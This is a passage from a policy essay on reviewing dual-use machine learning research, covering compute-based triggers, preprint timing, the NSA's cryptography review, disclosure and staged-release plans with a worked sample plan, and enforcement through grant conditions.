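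This would catch most attempts to train a large model. A modern chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require:

2.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.5 million chip-hours

With 2,000 chips, that is about 32 days. Few university teams could get that much time without asking someone.

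By contrast, a small experiment can be enough to first show that a cheaper training method is possible. The earlier example took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one chip could do in about 50 minutes. A paper on bypassing safeguards may need only an ordinary account with a hosted model.

Reviewing projects when researchers request computing time has other weaknesses. A computing centre may give a research group one large block of time to share among many projects, so the application contains little detail about any of them. The centre's staff know about hardware but may know nothing about weapons or cybercrime. A researcher who dislikes the questions can rent chips from a commercial provider instead.

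Companies could use the start of a training run in the same way. Somebody has to decide to give thousands of chips to one model for several weeks, and that person could refuse until the team has filled in a form and scheduled its tests. A request for sensitive biological data could start a review too.

These substitutes work for large or specialised models. For small experiments and new methods, there may be nothing to review until the researchers have a result, and their next step is often to post a preprint.

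### How quickly papers become public

Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv. The server holds more than 3 million submissions, and computer science accounts for the largest share of new ones, according to *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026). arXiv's *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) lists 10,471 computer science entries for that month, though the count was probably not final. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,750 hours, or a month's work for 11 people.

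Many authors post their papers online before a conference reviews them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) examined submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning and found that more than a quarter were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than half before their authors received reviews. If the conference had begun checking for misuse on the day of the deadline, more than a quarter of the submissions would already have been public.

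Computer security researchers seem to post papers early less often. *TopVenues* (2026) looked for preprints of 2,537 papers from four leading security conferences and found them for 742, or 29%. The true share may be higher, because the search compared titles and could miss renamed papers. Half of the matching preprints appeared at least 154 days before the start of the conference month. Even so, reviewers at these conferences probably see most papers before the public does. This is encouraging, because security papers often describe working attacks.

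Once a preprint is online, a reviewer can do very little. Authors give arXiv a permanent licence to distribute the paper, and if they withdraw it, arXiv keeps the original and adds a notice. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told the National Academies workshop that "the content is forever" because other people and AI systems copy it at once. He added that removing a paper can draw attention to it, so leaving a risky paper alone is sometimes safer.

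Researchers often release their code with the paper. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the workshop that most journals require authors to release their models or code. Journals do make exceptions for biosecurity, but Vinson said that editors decide these case by case and have no good general solution. In machine learning, researchers may also release the model weights.

Late review can also fail through simple error. The article on toxic molecules went online by mistake, despite the earlier cuts and checks, and stayed free to read for a month. People later asked Ekins for help designing chemical weapons, and he refused.

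A preprint server could check papers itself. Sever said bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for dangerous material and look more closely as the apparent risk rises. Sigurðsson said arXiv uses AI to find worrying papers, though it probably has fewer resources than people searching for something to exploit. Such screening is worth having because it covers authors without an institution. But an author whose paper is held up can post it on a personal website the same day.

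### Ninety days of review and a three-month lead

Reviewers also have to consider how soon someone else will reach the same result. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models gives a rough estimate of this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

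The federal review body for biology is supposed to advise a funder within 90 days where practicable. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1 for a 90-day review, the model would have come out on 30 November instead of 1 September. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi, which scored equally high, on 4 November, 26 days before the reviewed model would have come out.

This is a good reason not to copy the 90-day review as a last step before every release. A delay that applies to only one company or country may only change who releases a given level of ability first. In this case, the first release would also have been the one nobody could withdraw.

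But the index measures general ability, so the comparison does not show that a 90-day review is useless or that every dangerous ability spreads in three months. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured Kimi's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Kimi could therefore match Fable 5.1 overall and still be less useful to a criminal, at least until someone retrains it.

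The gap also depends on who measures it and when. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grew because no better open model had appeared by early December. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

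The two periods also start at different times. The biology review happens before anyone funds the work, so it need not delay a finished product. A developer could likewise start a 90-day review while still collecting data and planning its tests, then leave only a short check for the end. Even a temporary delay can help if software companies use it to repair their products.

Moonshot's release schedule left time for that short check. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company offered Kimi as a hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still change its mind about releasing the weights. Twelve days is too short for a study with volunteers but long enough for a set of automated tests.

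None of these figures applies to a paper that describes a method, which others may be able to copy within days.

### When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

Computer scientists have tried both early and late review. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments might use university research on encryption to make their messages unreadable.

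Early review of cryptography research began with grant proposals. In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, agreed to send them to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), NSF would not accept an NSA objection without reasons.

The NSA still missed the most important project. It approved an application from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to develop RSA, a system that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA knew more about codes than almost anyone, so a university committee reading a vague machine learning proposal could hardly expect to do better.

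NSF later added a requirement to report results during the work. Its December 1980 grant to Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, required him to tell NSF immediately about any result that might need to be secret, and then to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. When Rivest applied for a new grant, MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different ones. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

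Review before publication took longer to arrange. In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, apparently on his own initiative, to warn that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might break arms-export law. The conference went ahead. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law to restrict such research but had no political support.

In 1980 a higher-education association set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the NSA would promptly suggest any changes, cuts or delays. Authors could ignore the advice, and those who disagreed with it could appeal to a committee of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA.

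One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. His encryption device had briefly been under a government secrecy order. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It found security problems in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with the solutions. This is a better record than the H5N1 review's, but Wallerstein described unusually easy conditions. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency understood the subject and knew exactly which results would interfere with its work.

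The NSA was still not fully satisfied. Journals received the papers at the same time as the agency, so it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before anyone could stop it. The risk would grow as more companies and researchers entered the field.

The system lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because people found so many new uses for cryptography. Conflict over review continued for years, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists grant clauses on prepublication review among its causes. The NSA relied more on its influence over research funding and technical standards.

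Machine learning today is much more like cryptography after its voluntary review system collapsed than before. The field produces thousands of papers a month, includes many companies, and has no single agency that understands all the possible harms. Voluntary review might still work for a specialty with few researchers, such as models trained on data about dangerous viruses.

Inman's later views also give a reason not to stop research based on a proposal. He said that foreign governments had adopted the new encryption more slowly than he feared, and that in hindsight he would have wanted to know how soon it could protect American companies and government information. If the NSA had understood Rivest's proposal, it might have blocked one of the most useful inventions in computing.

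### One project on two schedules

Suppose a university team wants to train a language model to repair faulty software. The plan is ready on 11 January 2027, training takes five weeks, and writing the paper takes six. Three weeks into training, the team discovers that the model is very good at exploiting the faults it finds.

The table compares a proposal review that follows the biology timetable with a review by the conference. It assumes that each federal-style review takes the full 90 days and that the unexpected result leads to a second review.

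| Event | Review at the proposal | Review at the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan ready | 11 January: the team sends it to reviewers | 11 January: the team asks only for computing time |
| Training starts | 12 April | 1 March |
| Attack ability appears | 3 May: the team stops, and reports it by 4 May | 22 March: the team carries on |
| Training ends | 16 August, after a second review | 5 April |
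| Paper, code and weights go online | 27 September | 17 May |
| Conference decides | At a later conference | 24 September |

The early schedule delays publication by 19 weeks. Its first review probably finds nothing, since the plan describes a repair tool, and its second happens only because the team noticed the problem and reported it. On the late schedule, the conference decides 130 days after the public could first download the model.

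A mixed schedule would waste less time. On 11 January the team answers a few questions on its computing request. By 25 January a reviewer asks the team to test the model for attack skills after three weeks of training. The test finds such skills on 22 March, and the team reports them the next day. Training continues on isolated computers, because the main danger is in releasing the model.

The reviewers then have 55 days to decide what the team may release on 17 May, while the team finishes training and writes the paper. If the reviewers need longer, the team can publish the paper and hold back the weights. But this works only if the January reviewer thinks to ask a team building a repair tool whether its model can also be used for attacks.

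## What would a risk mitigation and communication plan contain for a machine learning paper?

Reviewers who find a project risky but worth doing have to decide what the team should change and what it may publish. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, they recorded these decisions in a risk mitigation plan. NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a companion guide to both policies, describes what a plan could contain. Reviewers did not have to follow the guide, but it gives them many choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and most of these have a counterpart in machine learning.

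### What a biology plan contained

A plan named the principal investigator (PI) and the responsible official at the institution. It gave the dates and details of earlier reviews, described each risk and explained how the institution would deal with it. The institutional review entity (IRE) could combine several kinds of measure:

- **Change the experiment.** The team might use a weakened strain, or one that existing drugs can treat, if this would still answer the scientific question.
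- **Add security.** The laboratory might need stricter biosafety or biosecurity measures than the PI had proposed.
- **Test countermeasures.** The team could find out whether existing drugs or vaccines work against the altered agent, and report this in the paper if they do.
- **Train the staff.** People working on the project might need extra or more frequent training in its particular risks.
- **Review more often.** The plan could name results that would send the project back to the IRE before the team went any further.
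- **Drop part of the work.** The guide expects this to be very rare and encourages the IRE to consult the funder, which could consider classifying the research instead.

A new drug might later make a result less worrying, or a new technology might make it easier to misuse. If the IRE revised a plan for such reasons, the institution had 30 days to tell the funder, which had to approve the changes. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, institutions normally had to keep completed plans until three years after the grant ended, and for at least eight years in all.

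NIH acknowledged that no plan can remove all risk. It also thought "weighing" risks against benefits was a misleading term, because reviewers can rarely measure the two in the same units. It expected reviewers to use phrases such as "highly likely" instead of percentages.

### Choices about communication

The guide gives five options for communicating a result:

1. Publish it as it is.
2. Publish it with added context, such as its value to public health, the safety measures in the laboratory and the fact that reviewers considered misuse.
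3. Publish it without certain details, and send those privately to people who need them.
4. Share it only with selected people.
5. Tell nobody.

The second option answers critics and may reassure the public, but it does not make a dangerous method any harder to follow.

The team separately chooses whether to publish immediately or wait for a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", such as the arrival of an effective treatment. NIH wanted restrictions to be "the rare exception rather than the rule".

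Reviewers choose among these options by asking how much skill and equipment a reader would need to repeat the work, and how much is already public in papers, conference talks, abstracts and press releases. If the team plans to share details privately, the reviewers also have to name the recipients and explain how the details will reach them. The H5N1 redaction failed at this step. Reviewers also ask whether anyone can enforce the plan and whether the team needs a backup.

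### The narrower plan of 2026

Under the United States Government's 2026 policy, the plan's only purpose is to keep a project from becoming DGOF. The plan can include changes to the experiment, strong cybersecurity, limits on access to laboratories and materials, controls on transferring technology, and disclosure to journal publishers before the team submits a manuscript.

The policy's definition adds that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". This is confusing, because potential DGOF projects are the ones that need a plan. It probably means that having a plan doesn't make forbidden work permissible.

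The policy no longer offers the 2014 guide's range of publication choices. If a journal asks, authors use a cover letter to describe their precautions, any limits the funder placed on information, and the status of the IRE's review. Journals "could consider" stricter review for such papers. A machine learning committee would therefore learn more from the 2014 guide, since many of the committee's cases would involve experiments that are safe to run but have risky results.

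### Machine learning counterparts

| Measure in biology | Machine learning counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a weakened strain | Train a smaller model, or leave dangerous material out of the training data | Anyone who has the weights may be able to train the ability back in |
| Tighten laboratory security | Isolate the computers and limit who can copy the weights | It stops working once the team releases the model |
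| Check that drugs or vaccines work | Give advance notice to whoever can fix the flaw, then confirm the fix | Some weaknesses have no fix |
| Add context | Publish an outside assessment with the paper | The method is still as easy to copy |
| Leave out details | Withhold weights, training data, code or working prompts | Skilled readers may reconstruct them |
| Share with selected people | Offer managed access to vetted applicants, or hosted access so that they never receive a copy | Someone has to vet the applicants and pay for the hosting |
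| Wait for an agreed endpoint | Release in stages, starting with the least capable or most restricted version | Another team may publish first |

These measures work best together. For example, a team could publish its paper, withhold the weights and let vetted users try a hosted model.

### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. The company released progressively larger versions over the next nine months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

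OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined the debate that followed. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited much longer.

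A University of Washington team used a quicker release process for Grover, a model it designed to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. The team published the dataset and the code for building the model. For several months it sent the weights for the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, and then it released them to everyone.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may not have been the reason, since the model may have been too weak to attract many criminals. The delay may still have helped despite the students' success, because many people who could have misused a free download could not have trained a copy. But OpenAI had no flaw to repair during those nine months and no clear test for deciding when the public was ready.

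### Protein designs and DNA screening

The protein design work had a much clearer endpoint. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to create more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 proteins of concern. Many of the corresponding DNA sequences got past the software that screens DNA orders.

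The researchers, led by a group at Microsoft, told the software's suppliers before publishing. Updated software then caught about 97% of the sequences the team considered most likely to work, which is only a partial fix.

The published paper describes the problem and the improvement, but the public cannot download the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds them in tiers based on how dangerous they are. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and sign an agreement if the organisation approves them. The restrictions have no fixed end date, though the arrangement allows for the material to be declassified and for another organisation to take over.

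Someone had agreed to run the access system before the paper came out, which avoided the main defect of the H5N1 redaction. The system also gives other scientists a way to check the work. The main gap is that the restriction has no expiry date, so it could continue simply because nobody has time to reconsider it.

### Anthropic's lattice cryptography results

Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it to resist future quantum computers. In November 2026, unreleased Claude models produced a new quantum method for attacking some of these problems.

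Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then withheld the results from everyone else for 14 days until it published the papers on 30 November. Otto (2026) says in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that rumours began before the papers appeared. *The Guardian* reported on 28 November that AI companies had cryptographic findings that might threaten the security of the whole internet.

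On the day of publication, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Even against their smallest versions, it would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks would need vastly fewer, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

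The new method matters because of how its cost grows. If *n* measures the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed, the running time is roughly:

n^(constant × log n)

This grows much more slowly than cryptographers expected, so increasing *n* would add less security than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would make it practical.

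The assessment was probably the most valuable part of the disclosure. Readers who had seen alarming rumours got an independent estimate along with the result. The next day, Ryan (2026), who writes for the security company Trail of Bits, published further advice for software developers in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Ryan also found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

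Two weeks was enough time to assess the attack, but not to replace the standards. If the attack had been practical, the same schedule would have left users of the standards exposed. The panel told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could support and design systems so that they could replace one method quickly.

CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A communication plan can therefore require a team to publish more than it otherwise would, including failed attacks, which rarely make an exciting paper but help others decide which systems to trust.

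### Two other cryptography disclosures

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find an attack on HAWK, an experimental system for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, but waited until it published its results in July to notify the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. It also sent advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. The HAWK team then withdrew the system from NIST's evaluation (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

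A delay of about a month was enough because HAWK was still a candidate and the people who needed to act were easy to find. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously.

By contrast, US agencies gave no details of another set of discoveries when they announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The National Security Agency also called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

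Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that a discovery about current algorithms was new, valid and separate from the lattice results. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms but said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

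It is too early to judge this decision to withhold details. Secrecy may give operators time to replace vulnerable systems before attackers know what to look for. But it also keeps operators from knowing which systems to replace first, and outside experts from checking how serious the problem is. A plan that gives the public only a warning should at least say when someone will decide whether to release more.

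### When withholding helps

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which offers one way to explain why these cases turned out differently.

Attackers gain little from information they would have found anyway or lack the skill to use. Those who gain most can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. A team can use this distinction to decide what to withhold. A paper's central idea may help experts most, while code helps people with less skill and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

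Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, a solution exists, and they can apply it widely at a reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer may be able to write a complete fix in weeks, and automatic updates can then deliver it to millions of computers. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all visitors at once.

Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Scientists first have to find a vaccine that works, and for some viruses, such as HIV, they have not found one. Manufacturers then have to make doses, and health workers have to give them to people one at a time. An attacker with the recipe for a virus could use it long before this work is finished.

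Many uses of AI exploit habits that are even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful nearly all the time. Detection software might help, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls. Attackers can also learn from a detector. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

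Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Their argument also needs updating because developers of hosted models, which were much less common in 2020, can repair safeguards for every user at once.

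#### A simple test for delay

Suppose a team tells defenders about a flaw immediately but delays publishing it. Defenders need *F* weeks to fix it, attackers would find it themselves after *A* weeks, and the team waits *D* weeks. The time during which attackers know about an unfixed flaw is:

exposure = F − (the smaller of D and A), or zero if this is negative

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Time to fix (F) | Time for attackers to find it (A) | Exposure if the team publishes at once | Exposure after a 4-week delay | Exposure after a 12-week delay |
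|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass for a hosted model | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | None | None |
| Flaw in a widely used program | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Flaw that attackers are about to find | 12 weeks | 1 week | 12 weeks | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |

In the second row, waiting longer than eight weeks gains nothing because attackers have the information by then. If a flaw has no fix, delay only postpones the exposure. OpenAI was in roughly this position with GPT-2, whereas the protein team had software to update.

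The formula leaves out one benefit of publishing early, which is that more people may start working on a fix. It also assumes the team can estimate *A*, but that estimate is often a guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that a model run behind the summer findings cost about $100,000 and that people then spent several hundred hours checking the results. A rival with a similar model could afford that, but Mythos Preview was closed to the public at the time. The estimate of *A* therefore depended partly on when other developers would release an equally capable model.

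Teams often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result, so waiting is pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, because every team could use it and nobody would ever wait. They suggest asking what the whole field should do in the same situation. This is a good rule for a conference or a group of companies that can act together, but a single team that follows it when rivals will certainly publish next week may make a sacrifice that protects nobody.

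### Is partial access possible?

Withholding details from the public usually means deciding who else can have them. Jim Brase, who doubted that developers could release a biological design system in steps, gave the National Academies workshop a second objection to tiered access: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control."

For anything that people can download, a short calculation supports him. Suppose a developer sends a model's weights to 50 vetted laboratories, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

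1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With ten laboratories, the chance of a leak is about 10%. Vetting can lower the risk from each recipient, but a single leak would make the weights permanently public.

Hosted access largely avoids this problem, and the developer can give a security researcher permissions that ordinary users do not have. But Brase's objection still applies to the model's outputs. If a user gets one dangerous design from a hosted tool, closing the account will not delete the user's copy.

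Some participants at the workshop proposed starting with limited access and widening it as people learn more about the risks. The strongest reason is that a developer can always open access later but can never withdraw weights after releasing them. Imperiale added that scientists already control access to data about human subjects, and Richard Sever borrowed the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" from that field.

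Limited access puts people outside the first group at a disadvantage. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Brave New Coin's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Is a Bigger Threat to DeFi Than Quantum Computing* describes the project as a defensive coalition of about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Choosing companies whose software reaches billions of people makes sense if the aim is to fix flaws quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may need the same help and have no contact at an AI company.

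Someone also has to administer tiered access. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores research data, thought it would be fairly easy to build but found it harder to say who should run it. She told the National Academies workshop that researchers should not have to. Several US universities are setting up networks of specialists to help researchers decide what data to share. Dryad already checks every submission and refers authors to more restricted repositories when it decides not to publish their data. A machine learning department could use similar services, though the staff would need training in how people misuse models.

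Another participant wanted to reserve the strongest measures for the most serious threats. This would also keep the work manageable, since a committee that sets up managed access for every slightly worrying paper will soon lack the time to vet everyone who requests access.

### A sample plan

The plan below is for the invented model that repairs faulty software. On 22 March 2027 the team discovers that the model can also exploit the faults it finds. The team wants to publish on 17 May. The names and test results are also invented.

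| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| **Project** | A language model for repairing software. Principal investigator: Martin Hale. |
| **Risk** | In the March test, the model wrote working attacks for 31 of 50 known flaws. It also found unknown flaws in 12 widely used free programs. |
| **Decision-maker** | Joan Petrie, dean of research, decides on every release after hearing the review committee. Her deputy decides if she is away. Neither works on the project or profits from it. |
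| **During training** | The team keeps the model on isolated computers, repeats the attack test every week and tells Petrie within 24 hours if the score passes 40 out of 50. |
| **Advance notice** | By 5 April the team tells the maintainers of the 12 programs about the flaws and offers suggested repairs. |
| **Published on 17 May** | The paper, the repair results, the overall attack score and an outside expert's assessment. The paper does not name any program that still has an unfixed flaw. |
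| **Withheld** | The weights, the working attacks and the training examples that pair flaws with attacks. Only the team and two outside testers can see them. |
| **Managed access** | From 17 May, up to 30 vetted software maintainers can use a hosted version on their own programs. The university's computing centre checks applications within ten working days and keeps records of use. |
| **Conditions for public hosted access** | Maintainers have fixed at least 11 of the 12 programs, and neither outside tester can get a working attack from the hosted version in 40 hours. |
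| **Conditions for releasing weights** | An outside test, including further training by the testers, finds that the weights add little to the attack tools available to the public on 17 May 2027. |
| **Review dates** | 17 July and 17 September, and within a week of any leak or serious misuse. |
| **If something leaks** | The team warns the affected maintainers within 24 hours. Petrie suspends hosted access if it could make the damage worse. |
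| **Expiry** | The plan ends on 17 November 2027. The team then publishes the withheld examples and attacks unless Petrie renews the restriction, for six months at most, and publishes her reasons. The weights stay private until she makes a separate decision, which is due the same day. |

The maintainers get 42 days' notice before the paper appears. Restrictions on the text end automatically, but restrictions on the weights do not, because old attacks become less useful as people install repairs, while a model may go on finding new flaws. If every restriction ended automatically, the weights could be released permanently because of a missed meeting, but if none did, Petrie could keep everything private by doing nothing.

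Running the hosted version on four chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $35,000 over the six months, not counting staff time. The university should reserve the money before Petrie approves the plan. Otherwise the team may have to either close the service or release the weights, which would be cheaper to share.

The condition for weights is strict because its comparison date is fixed. Other developers may release much stronger attack tools by November, but the testers would still compare the model with what was available in May. Petrie could approve a later comparison date if the model clearly no longer adds anything, but would have to explain the change.

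The paper itself may be the riskiest part of the plan, because a skilled team could use its description of the training method to build a similar model without seeing the withheld examples. The outside testers should therefore try to reproduce the model's attack ability before 17 May, using only the draft paper. If they succeed with little effort, withholding the weights will give much less protection than assumed in the plan, and Petrie will have to decide whether to shorten the methods section or delay the paper.

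## Can funding conditions enforce review of machine learning research?

American dual-use review relies on federal funding for enforcement. A university that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants, which is a serious threat to a medical school but does not affect a company without grants. Funding conditions could make many university researchers submit their machine learning papers for review, but nearly all the organisations that build the leading models would not be subject to them.

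### How a grant condition becomes enforceable

A dual-use policy binds researchers only when an agency makes it part of a grant, because the policy is not a law. NIH does this in the Notice of Award, which sets out what the recipient has agreed to. The standard wording, on an NIH page archived in 2019, makes each award subject to terms included in the notice "either directly or by reference". One document included by reference is NIH's general grants policy, so the agency can add a duty to thousands of grants by changing that one document.

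An agency can also set funding terms for a single project. Under the 2024 policy, NIH planned to review a project's mitigation plan and then add suitable terms to the project's Notice of Award.

If a recipient breaks a term of a grant, the agency can suspend or terminate the grant. In serious cases the government can also debar a person or organisation, making them ineligible for grants and contracts from all federal agencies for a set period.

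Certification can also expose recipients to liability under the False Claims Act. A recipient who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can be liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. On a $500,000 grant, that could mean more than $1.5 million. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

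The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. Courts also consider whether officials usually pay when they know someone has broken the rule. An agency that never enforces its review policy therefore makes a later fraud case harder to win.

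### The 2026 penalties

Under the United States Government's 2026 policy, a violation can lead to immediate loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-sciences funding. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. They must also require recipients to confirm that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act.

Some of these penalties predate 2026. SciShield's *Understanding the New U.S. Policy on Dual Use Research of Concern*, a guide from a laboratory software company, quotes a section of the 2024 policy under which an institution could already lose funding for its other life-sciences research. Eastern Illinois University's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* repeats this penalty in the university's own rules. The main additions in 2026 are the five-year maximum and the link to the False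 Claims Act.

Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to put the new terms into their awards, according to the lawyer Cara Baer in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Baer adds that the reach of the False Claims Act will depend on each award's wording. It could extend to progress reports and payment requests as well as the PI's attestation.

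Officials would probably hesitate to impose the largest penalty except after a scandal. A university that receives $200 million a year for life sciences could lose $1 billion over five years for one PI's violation, and hundreds of unrelated projects would stop. A smaller penalty that officials imposed regularly might deter more people.

### The EcoHealth case

No institution seems to have publicly lost federal money for breaking the 2012 or 2014 dual-use policies. The closest case is EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its grant carried a condition that came from a separate 2014 pause on funding some gain-of-function experiments, and later from the 2017 review of pandemic pathogens.

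HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) gives the government's account. In 2016, NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to build hybrid coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth thought the viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous and offered to stop if any of them grew unusually well. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply, but added a grant term requiring EcoHealth to stop working with any hybrid that grew more than ten times better than its parent strain and to send NIH the data. NIH mistakenly left this term out of the 2017 notice and restored a revised version in 2018.

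EcoHealth's next annual report was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH found that one experiment in it may have exceeded the limit, and found no sign that EcoHealth had told the agency. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought it was more likely a different experiment and asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have copies, and the Wuhan institute did not provide them.

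NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant in August 2022. In January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, as Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reported. This was more than five years after the missed deadline, and the case drew far more political attention than an ordinary breach would. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* credits the evidence to a congressional investigation of the pandemic.

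The numerical limit was the most useful part of the condition because officials could compare a graph with it instead of arguing about the word "dangerous". A machine learning grant could similarly require a team to stop and report if its model solves more than an agreed number of hacking tasks. The condition's weakness was that NIH depended on EcoHealth to report on time and on a foreign partner, the Wuhan institute, to hand over its records. EcoHealth was responsible for the institute's compliance but could not make it send the notebooks. A funder of machine learning research could avoid some of this trouble by requiring teams to deposit their test results and training logs as they go.

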